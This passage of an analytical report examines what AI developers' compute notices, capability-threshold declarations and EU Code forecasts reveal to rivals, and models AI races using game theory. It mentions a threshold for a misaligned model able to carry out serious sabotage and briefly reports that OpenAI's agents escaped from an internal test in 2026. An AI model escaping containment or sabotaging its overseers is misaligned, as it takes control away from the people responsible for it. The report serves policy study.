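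The public can identify some of Anthropic's duplicates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) states that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and TecAdmin reports the same of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the four names stand for at most two models. But Anthropic also released cheaper models during this period, including Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026) and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October (CNA, *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*). Their release dates don't show whether they needed separate pre-training runs.

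A model's knowledge cutoff, the date up to which its training data extends, can help a little. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.2, so some of its training must have happened after June data became available, within about five months of its release. A rival still couldn't tell whether Anthropic had begun a new pre-training run that summer or had added recent data to an older model. A public EU notice would help settle this, because it would be due for a new run above 10^25 FLOP but not for an update.

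### How much earlier a notice could come

A notice could also warn rivals of a model before its release. If the notice became public on the day training began, it would come before release by the length of the training run, usually two to four months, plus the time the developer then spent on post-training and testing. The time for post-training and testing varies more, and developers rarely disclose it. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, reporting that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before release, as Field and colleagues recall. The training run took 90 to 100 days according to a leaked estimate, so a notice on its first day would have come about nine months before release (own calculation).

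GPT-4 is an old case, and companies now release models much more often. If a training run took 60 days and the work afterwards took 30, the warning would shrink to three months. If the developer trained on 100,000 H100s and filed a notice within two weeks of passing 10^26 FLOP, the notice would come between day 29 and day 43 of the run, leaving only seven to nine weeks before release (own calculations).

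A long warning would be harder to use if the developer trained often. Suppose a company started a new run every eleven weeks and took nine months to bring each model to market. At any moment it would have three or four unreleased models at different stages (own calculation). Rivals would know that several models were coming but might not know which notice was for the next release.

Some warnings would also be false alarms, because the model would never be released. According to Playtech, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than two months before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra had its own pre-training run and OpenAI had given public notice of it, competitors could have spent months preparing for a product that never arrived. They would still have learned of a training run that they could not have inferred from release dates alone.

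Rivals often hear of new models before release. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected insiders to leak milestones and companies to boast about their progress. When that happens, a public notice would mainly confirm a rumour. Rivals would learn most from a notice about a developer that kept quiet and had few leaks. But as long as the Commission keeps EU notices confidential, they will usually have to wait for that developer's release.

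## What does crossing a capability threshold tell a rival?

A rival can learn from a declared capability crossing which dangerous skill a competitor's model has, or may have. The declaration also suggests that current methods can produce that skill. A compute notice provides neither piece of information. But companies often declare a crossing because they can't rule one out, which makes the declaration weaker evidence that the model has the skill. Under plausible assumptions, a rival who thought there was a 30% chance that it did should raise that estimate to only about 50% after such a declaration.

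### How companies decide that a model has crossed

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI judges biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately, so a model can be High in biology and below High elsewhere.

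OpenAI calls a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, but The Decoder notes that it doesn't make the final decision. OpenAI publishes its findings in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a model's launch.

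OpenAI's separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sorts risks into three tiers. Its top tier for hacking closely matches the Critical definition. The framework explains that some tests can help rule out a crossing, but a strong result on them doesn't prove one. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on outside experts and attempts by human testers to misuse the model. A rival can't reproduce that judgment the way it can estimate training compute, by multiplying parameters by training tokens.

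Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has four capability thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- expertise that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- enough autonomy and access for a misaligned model, meaning one with harmful aims of its own, to carry out serious sabotage;
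- the ability to automate research, or to speed it up dramatically.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about risk, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds. Rivals can therefore see negative conclusions as well as positive ones, whereas they can rarely get negative ones from the compute rules. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. This promise doesn't cover weapons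 skills, so a rival could wait longer to learn of an unreleased model that was dangerous only in biology.

Rivals can learn less from other developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared the safety policies of eight companies and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A rival therefore can't take DeepSeek's silence about a capability threshold as evidence that its models haven't crossed one.

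### The crossings declared so far

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help novices make weapons, but it had not established that the model could. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* helps explain the decision. It allowed the company to keep its lighter safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model that came close needed the stronger ones.

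OpenAI made its most serious declaration in two steps. In August 2026, it said preliminary test results for Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

| Date | Company | Declaration | Basis |
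|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards activated | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | High in biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity (Astra) | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical in cybersecurity (Astra) | Finding after more tests |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI | Critical in cybersecurity (GPT-6 Cyber) | Company rating, published with results |

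### Reading a precautionary declaration

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a declared crossing is real:

P(real | declared) = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the rival's prior probability that there has been a crossing, s is the chance that the company declares a crossing when there is one, and f is the chance that it declares one when there isn't. A cautious company has a high s and a fairly high f. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 30% chance that Alder's model has crossed a threshold, and that Alder would declare a crossing 95% of the time if there was one and 40% of the time if there wasn't. After a declaration, Birch's estimate should rise to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.28), or about 50%.

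The table keeps the 30% prior and the 95% figure and varies only f (own calculations, with illustrative numbers).

| Chance of declaring when there is no crossing | Birch's estimate after a "yes" | Birch's estimate after a published "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 40% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 37% | 7% |

An honest developer's compute notice for a run well past the threshold belongs near the top row, because the developer is unlikely to miscount its operations by a factor of five. In the 40% row, the company's answer gives Birch 0.22 bits on average, a quarter of the 0.88 bits an error-free answer would give (own calculation).

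The last column hardly changes, because a company that declares a crossing whenever it is in doubt seldom misses a real one. A cautious company's published "no" is therefore better evidence than its "yes". This holds only if the company has tested for the capability and reports the result, because a company that never ran the tests would be silent whether or not it had crossed the threshold.

Astra shows how a later finding can strengthen a weak declaration. Suppose that after the precautionary announcement, Birch saw a 50% chance that Astra had really crossed the threshold, and that further tests would confirm a real crossing 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. A confirmation would then raise Birch's estimate to about 90% (own calculation). Between the two announcements, rivals had good reason to treat Astra's Critical status as uncertain.

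A precautionary declaration is much stronger evidence that a model is near or past the threshold than that it has crossed it. If Birch initially sees a 50% chance that Alder's model is near or past the threshold, and Alder would declare 95% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it is well below, the declaration raises Birch's estimate to 95% (own calculation). A competitor planning its next release may worry almost as much about a model just short of the threshold as about one just above it, though the distinction matters more to a regulator.

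Birch also has to guess f, and the companies give it little help. A declaration obliges a company to add safeguards before release or even during development, so the company has a reason to wait for good evidence. But declaring also advertises how powerful the model is, which is a reason to do it early. The six declarations on record are too few to show which motive is stronger, and outsiders rarely find out whether a precautionary declaration was right.

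### What a capability crossing adds

A compute notice covers a model's training as a whole, whereas a capability declaration names a field. If a rival knew only that an OpenAI model had crossed some threshold, and thought the three fields in the *Preparedness Framework* equally likely, it would gain log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, from learning which field it was (own calculation). The field also affects how much a competitor should care. A model that is good at finding software flaws is probably also good at writing software, which customers pay for, while knowledge of pathogens has a much smaller market.

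A rival can learn more from the details of the declaration. The Critical level in cybersecurity has two alternative definitions, so the label alone doesn't show which one a model met. OpenAI said in its September announcement that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access. This matches the first definition. The need for tools and access also suggests that the result depends partly on the software around the model, which isn't counted in training compute.

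Rivals also learn about what current methods can do. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 50% chance that these methods can produce a Critical hacking model and, if they can, a 60% chance that Alder has already built one. With the earlier error rates, a precautionary declaration from Alder raises the first estimate to about 65%, and a later confirmation raises it to about 93% (own calculations). Birch still wouldn't know how Alder built the model, but it would have a better reason to fund its own attempt.

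If a competitor crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, rivals could learn about its future speed as well as its current position. No compute notice would give a comparable warning. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in pace, or is expected to, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, compute and training methods each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain. After one year, a developer at that pace would be nine times ahead of a rival that started level and continued at the old rate (own calculation).

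Declarations can also expose work in progress. OpenAI told Axios in August 2026 that it had paused some work after assessing Astra's possible hacking ability. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Competitors thus learned of both the planned run and its delay. Under the EU rules, reinforcement learning on an existing model wouldn't require a new compute notice.

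Capability declarations are still a poor way to measure a lead. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers hacking. A rival could therefore see OpenAI cross twice in 2026 and Anthropic not at all, even if Anthropic's models were better at hacking.

The companies' biology thresholds can be compared more closely. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons resembles OpenAI's High level, and Anthropic acted on its threshold two months before OpenAI did. But both companies acted as a precaution, so the gap may reflect how cautious each was, or when it had a model to release, rather than a lead in capability. The standards also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

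The definitions also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and used the April update to clarify the threshold for automated research. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its framework. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model. Unlike 10^26 FLOP, which is a fixed amount of computation, "High" may not mean the same thing in 2027 as it did in 2025.

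### When test scores are already public

Rivals can often see a model's test results as well as its label, and the results are usually more detailed. In the earlier example, Alder's model scored 60 on a hacking test and Birch's scored 70. If both companies set their High level at 55 on that test, both would declare that they had crossed it, and the labels would not show the ten-point gap. Anyone who had seen the scores and knew the cutoff would learn nothing from the labels.

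In practice, capability labels depend partly on judgment, so rivals can learn a little from them beyond what the published scores show. They learn almost nothing from a High rating that they already expected from the scores in the system card. But if the company decides against that rating, rivals might reasonably suspect that unpublished tests revealed a weakness in the model.

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model that it rated Critical for cybersecurity, to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Since OpenAI had already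 rated Astra Critical, rivals probably expected the same rating for GPT-6 Cyber and so learned little from the rating itself.

The counts are far more useful, because a competitor can run its own model on the same software and see how many flaws it finds. The comparison would be rough, since the totals depend on how long OpenAI ran the model and how much its researchers helped. Most of the totals are also the company's own figures. Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, can partly make up for this because they don't come from the developer.

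Labels are most useful to rivals before the model's scores are published. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, and it began releasing the model in early September, so for a few weeks the announcement was among the best public evidence of Astra's hacking ability. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, this interval could be longer if the company uses a model internally and releases it much later or never.

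Labels and scores don't reveal a model's training compute to rivals. Anthropic lets outside reviewers see its Risk Reports with few redactions, but forbids them to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. If Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to what competitors are doing, it has to discuss in its Risk Report how its models compare with theirs. Rivals could learn from that discussion how far ahead or behind Anthropic believes they are.

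### Forecasts in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.1, companies that sign it must divide risks such as cyberattacks into tiers. For each tiered risk, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

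These forecasts could be more useful to a rival than the crossings themselves. If Birch thought Alder equally likely to reach the next tier in any of the next 24 months, a reliable forecast that narrowed this to six months would give Birch two bits of information before the event (own calculation). But the forecast could be wrong, and the Code treats what companies submit about future developments as subject to change.

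The Commission's AI Office receives the forecasts early. A signatory must finalise its safety framework, which includes the forecasts, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and must give the office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. If Alder had signed the Code and sent its notice on 24 January, the office would have had the forecast by the end of February, about two weeks before the run passed 10^26 FLOP (own calculation).

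Rivals see much less, because signatories publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information, which could easily include a forecast of the company's own progress. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its public summary, describes the tiers but gives no dates for reaching them.

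Some information could reach competitors through joint forecasts, which the Code allows. At its third meeting, in March 2026, the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' estimates into a regularly updated view of the whole industry, though the methods still needed work, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. At the next meeting, on 17 July, the taskforce discussed other subjects, including how to monitor models after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

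Averaging does little to hide individual forecasts when few companies contribute. Suppose five companies, including Birch, expect to reach the next tier in 12 months on average, and Birch's forecast is six months. Birch can work out that the other four average 13.5 months. If the average later falls to 11 months, and Birch has kept its forecast and learns that only one other company changed theirs, it can tell that this company now expects to get there five months sooner (own calculations). Birch wouldn't know which company it was, though it might be able to guess.

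The number of contributors could well be small. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. With 15 contributors, a five-month revision by one company would move the average by only ten days (own calculation).

The forecasts also stop when a company reaches its highest tier. OpenAI's scale for hacking ends at the third tier, which Astra appears to have reached in September 2026. Unless OpenAI adds a fourth, even the Commission would learn nothing from Measure 1.1 about when OpenAI's next advance in hacking might come.

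## What do race models predict when a crossing becomes known?

Race models, in which competitors trade safety against speed, differ in what they predict when a crossing becomes known. In the simplest one, two teams cut their precautions sharply if they learn that both have passed a threshold, and change nothing if they learn that neither has. If luck plays a large part in who wins, knowing more about a rival usually makes the race safer. In two models from 2026, competitors can also stop or slow down, and the outcome depends on how quickly each notices what the other has done. Threshold notices can reveal, after some delay, that a rival has sped up, but they are a poor way to find out that it has stopped.

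### A race the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

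Suppose Alder has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while Birch has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.2. Alder scores 0.3 and Birch scores 0.4, so Birch wins despite being less capable. Its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by dropping every precaution, provided the strongest keeps all of its own.

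Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three states of knowledge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The results below are for two teams.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth e × s, the difference in value between its own success and its rival's. But the team also accepts ε more disaster risk in the half of races it already wins. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(2e).

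With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. The equilibrium is then s = x/(1 + e). Stronger teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway.

With public information, everyone knows both capabilities, and safety depends on the gap between them, Δ. To beat a leader with safety s, the laggard would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. It could instead let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the laggard. The laggard is indifferent between these options when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level and wins. If their capabilities are almost equal, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

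The table gives the resulting chance of disaster (own calculations from the model).

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this a special case of an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true knowledge. Public information is at least as dangerous as private information at full enmity, but safer at an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1.

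No real developer fits the first column. Armstrong and colleagues defend that case on the grounds that teams may know their resources well but not how hard AI is to build. Private information is a more natural starting point for companies that already sell leading models and can test them, so the analysis below uses it.

### Adding a yes-or-no notice

Each team learns less from a threshold notice than it would if capabilities were public, because the notice shows only whether the other team's capability exceeds some level θ. The published model doesn't cover this case, but this report extends its reasoning to it. The extension assumes that both teams know their own capability, trust the notices and choose their safety levels after seeing them.

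Suppose Birch has capability x and knows that Alder's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between a lower limit a and some upper limit. The lower limit is 0 without a notice and θ if both teams have crossed.

If Birch reduces its safety by ε, its payoff from winning falls by ε. In equilibrium the stronger team wins, so Birch's chance of winning is (x − a) divided by the width of the range.

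The reduction also lets Birch beat some teams slightly stronger than itself. Let s′ be the rate at which equilibrium safety rises with capability. A team's score then rises by 1 − s′ for each unit of capability, so Birch overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger. The chance that Alder is one of them is this amount divided by the width of the range, and beating it is worth e × s. Setting gain equal to cost, ε and the width cancel, leaving

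e × s / (1 − s′) = x − a

Safety should rise steadily from zero at the lower limit, so try s = c(x − a), which makes s′ equal to c. The equation becomes e × c = 1 − c, so c = 1/(1 + e) and

s = (x − a) / (1 + e)

Without a notice, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), as Armstrong and colleagues found. Once both teams know that both have crossed the threshold θ, each chooses (x − θ)/(1 + e) instead. Each team therefore lowers its safety by θ/(1 + e), whatever its capability. With e = 1 and θ = 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 lowers its safety from 0.45 to 0.20.

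The formula no longer includes the upper limit. If Birch learns that neither team has crossed, it can rule out only rivals stronger than itself, to which it would have lost anyway, so it has no reason to change its level of safety. If it learns that both have crossed, it can rule out weak rivals, and it had been able to be careful because it might have faced one.

The winner's average capability gives the expected risk. With μ = 1, e = 1 and θ = 0.5, the stronger of two teams that have both crossed has an average capability of 0.5 + (2/3 × 0.5), or 0.833. Its average safety is 0.833/2 = 0.417 without a notice and 0.333/2 = 0.167 with one, so a notice raises the chance of disaster from 58% to 83%. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds (own calculations, with e = μ = 1).

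| Threshold θ | Chance that both teams have crossed | Risk in those races without a notice | Risk after both learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 63% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 58% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 53% | 93% |

The notice has a modest effect if most teams pass the threshold. It has a large effect if only the strongest teams pass, but both teams in a race seldom do. If the threshold θ is 0, every team passes and the notice changes nothing. New York's list would be similar once it includes every well-known developer.

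Full disclosure would produce the same average risks as the last column. Two teams above 0.5 are on average 1/6 apart, so the leader's average safety would be 0.167, again giving a risk of 83%. Individual races would still differ between the two policies, because two strong teams far apart could be quite safe under full disclosure but wouldn't know about the gap under a yes-or-no notice.

The averages match only because enmity (e) is 1. If enmity is 0.5 and θ is still 0.5, the notice raises the risk from 44% to 78%, while full disclosure raises it only to 67% (own calculations). A notice that omits the size of the lead can therefore be more dangerous than publishing both capabilities.

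This derivation no longer works if only one team has crossed. Alder, above the threshold, knows that Birch's capability is between 0 and θ, while Birch knows that Alder's is between θ and μ. Because their beliefs differ, they no longer follow the same rule, and teams with equal scores would have different capabilities and safety levels. Each team's best choice depends on the other's rule, so solving for both takes a pair of linked equations instead of the single one above. With θ = 0.5, only one team crosses in half of all races, so the 25-point increase in the both-crossed case is little evidence of whether a system of notices would raise the average risk across all races.

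The extension also treats θ as a level of capability, but a compute notice would rule out weak rivals less reliably than a capability notice would. If the teams had already assumed that both were above the threshold, they would have cut safety before any notice appeared.

### When luck also decides the winner

In reality, the team with the highest score may not win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the earlier model but let performance change only the odds. If k is a team's performance, x − s, then

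chance that team 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The parameter m is decisiveness. At m = 0 each side wins half the time whatever it does. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20 (own calculations). As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. In that limit, the 2023 paper's general private-information formula also reproduces the extension above, if each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between θ and μ.

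For μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information up to a decisiveness of about 6, and riskier above that. Having no information is never riskier than having private information.

Two exactly equal teams do not race to the bottom on safety if luck matters enough (low decisiveness, m). Near a tie, reducing safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε × m/4. An extra win is worth e × s, where e is enmity and s is safety, while the added disaster risk lowers the team's expected return by ε/2. The teams therefore settle at s = 2/(m × e), or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the disaster risk is zero at m = 2, 63% at m = 6 and 89% at m = 20 (own calculations).

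When information is private, the danger comes from weak teams, which take risks because they expect to be behind. Their behaviour changes more slowly as decisiveness falls. At low decisiveness, public information helps because close rivals have little to gain from cutting corners and distant rivals can see that they are far apart.

The jump from 58% to 83% in the yes-or-no case therefore applies to a fully decisive race. In a race with more luck, two teams that learned they had both crossed would have less reason to cut their precautions. Finding out how much less would require a separate calculation.

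Outsiders can't measure m directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low in new fields and high when a technology builds on an existing one or is close to completion. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could be built soon. American spending then rose steeply, and the Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test even though Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

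On this view, compute could partly decide an AI race because adding more improves models fairly predictably, but the outcome would remain uncertain because a method that needs less compute, such as reasoning training, can change who leads. A crossing of 10^26 FLOP would be more alarming to a rival that expected compute alone to decide the race.

Other cases in the paper show how information can calm a race or intensify it. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Reliable information would probably have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 intensified competition because it showed the United States that it was a close second, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite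 project. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

Races also become more dangerous in the model if both the winner's and the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster. Each side then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and invests less in safety. AI companies all release and use their own systems, so this version may fit them better than one in which only the winner can cause harm.

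In an online summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager supported their argument by noting that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still spent heavily on safety. That evidence is weaker now because developers withhold more about their strongest models. The authors also warned readers against changing their minds too much because of any single theoretical model, including their own.

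### Finding out that a rival has stopped

Teams in these models choose their level of safety once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The leading firm's advances expose both to a disaster that would end all their profits. The danger ends once both have stopped.

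If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races indefinitely. At some level of technology, a firm would want to stop if its rival stayed at that level too. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so the technology never goes beyond that level.

Delay in detection weakens this reasoning. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps advancing, and it remains exposed to disaster until the rival notices. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, although there are also equilibria in which they stop.

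In the paper's numerical example, stopping first is no longer worthwhile when detection takes more than 15 units of time on average. While the race continues, disaster arrives after one unit on average. The detection delay must be this long because stopping together is worth about 8.5 times as much to each firm as racing forever (own calculation), so even a small chance of a timely response makes stopping first worthwhile. Greater danger makes cooperation easier in this model because it reduces the value of racing more than the value of stopping.

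Slow detection does more damage if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop, and define trust as the probability that it is rational instead. With low trust, the firms race forever in every equilibrium. With intermediate trust, they may either stop together or race forever. With high trust, a firm benefits from stopping first, and an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises.

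Faster detection can then make firms less likely to stop. If two firms expect to stop at the same moment, each could secretly continue until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. The sooner a firm can confirm this, the less it loses by waiting, but if both wait, neither stops. Faster detection also makes stopping first more attractive, but perhaps not enough to make a firm do so unless detection is much faster.

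The table shows both effects in the paper's example at one level of trust, an 8% chance that the rival is rational. The delays are converted from the paper's detection rates.

| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units of time | Stopping together, or racing forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | Racing forever only |
| Less than 0.56 | One firm may stop first and the other follow; racing forever becomes less likely as the delay shrinks |

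Even with immediate detection, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 30% at this level of trust. With the same parameters, however, faster detection is harmful only if trust is between about 7% and 12% (own calculations), where the firms doubt each other so much that they can barely coordinate. At 50% trust, faster detection helps.

Threshold notices show that a company has advanced, but a company that stops has nothing to file, so the notices don't provide the kind of signal these firms need. After Alder crosses 10^26 FLOP, Birch hears nothing further, whether Alder has given up larger runs or is still on the way to 10^27.

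Suppose Birch gives a 20% chance that Alder stopped right after crossing 10^26. If Alder didn't stop and its compute grows four- to sixfold a year, its next crossing should come about 15 to 20 months later. If every month in that period is equally likely and any notice would be public and prompt, Birch's estimate would still be 20% after 14 months of silence. It would rise to 38% after 18 months, and Birch couldn't be sure until 20 months had passed (own calculations). The real wait would be longer under the current rules.

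Actual pauses are also harder to interpret than the permanent stops in the model. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was far too short to affect the expected date of the next crossing. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on the race no longer holds if firms can resume. Rivals could then race past that limit, although the threat of resuming might also support an earlier stop.

### Progress that rivals see late

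In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which they can change at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing together at speed g.

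The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profit from going faster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. A firm that races instead of pacing gains 1 − g in speed. If only one firm races, its profit grows faster by (1 − g) × α. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by only (1 − g) × (α − β), because each also loses from the other's progress.

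If the disaster rate, suitably averaged over the race, is below the smaller of these amounts, firms can't sustain pacing in the model's basic equilibrium. If it is above the larger, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing isn't. If it is between the two amounts, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed lag L. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unnoticed for the length of the lag and build up a lead of L × (1 − g). By the time its rival sees this and responds, the lead is permanent. In the middle range of danger, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the lag is below some limit. They can sustain it at any lag if the danger is great enough, and can't sustain it at all if the danger is small enough.

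If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, one of the paper's sets of parameters (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) gives a longest workable lag of 0.09 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9 (own calculations). Raising the disaster rate by 50%, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes the longest workable lag about seven times as long. The units of time are arbitrary, so these figures can't be converted into months for real companies.

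These results assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own future profits, and that hidden models earn no profit and pose no danger until they are deployed. The second assumption is doubtful because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test in 2026. If internal models can cause disasters, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger sooner, so breaking the agreement would be somewhat less attractive.

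Crossing notices are more useful here than in *Racing to Ruin*, because rivals need to detect progress. Suppose Alder and Birch both cross 10^26 FLOP and agree that their largest runs will at most double each year. Neither should reach 10^27 for about 40 months. If Alder secretly grows its runs fivefold a year, it crosses 10^27 after 17 months, and a prompt public notice reveals the violation, but by then its runs are 3.7 times as large as Birch's (own calculations). If Alder sped up but stayed just below 10^27, no notice would appear.

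Fudenberg and Koh suggest a more direct remedy, which is to have independent evaluators work inside companies and report on progress before deployment. These evaluators could in principle report what a model can actually do, and so expose a firm that broke the spirit of the agreement by using better methods rather than larger training runs.

### Milestones in innovation contests

Economists who study innovation contests usually want competitors to work harder, but their models also help explain why a rival might respond to a crossing by trying harder or by giving up. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, models participants who don't know whether a project is feasible and learn from their own work and one another's progress. When one participant reaches a milestone, the others become more confident that the project can succeed, but those who are behind may become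 discouraged.

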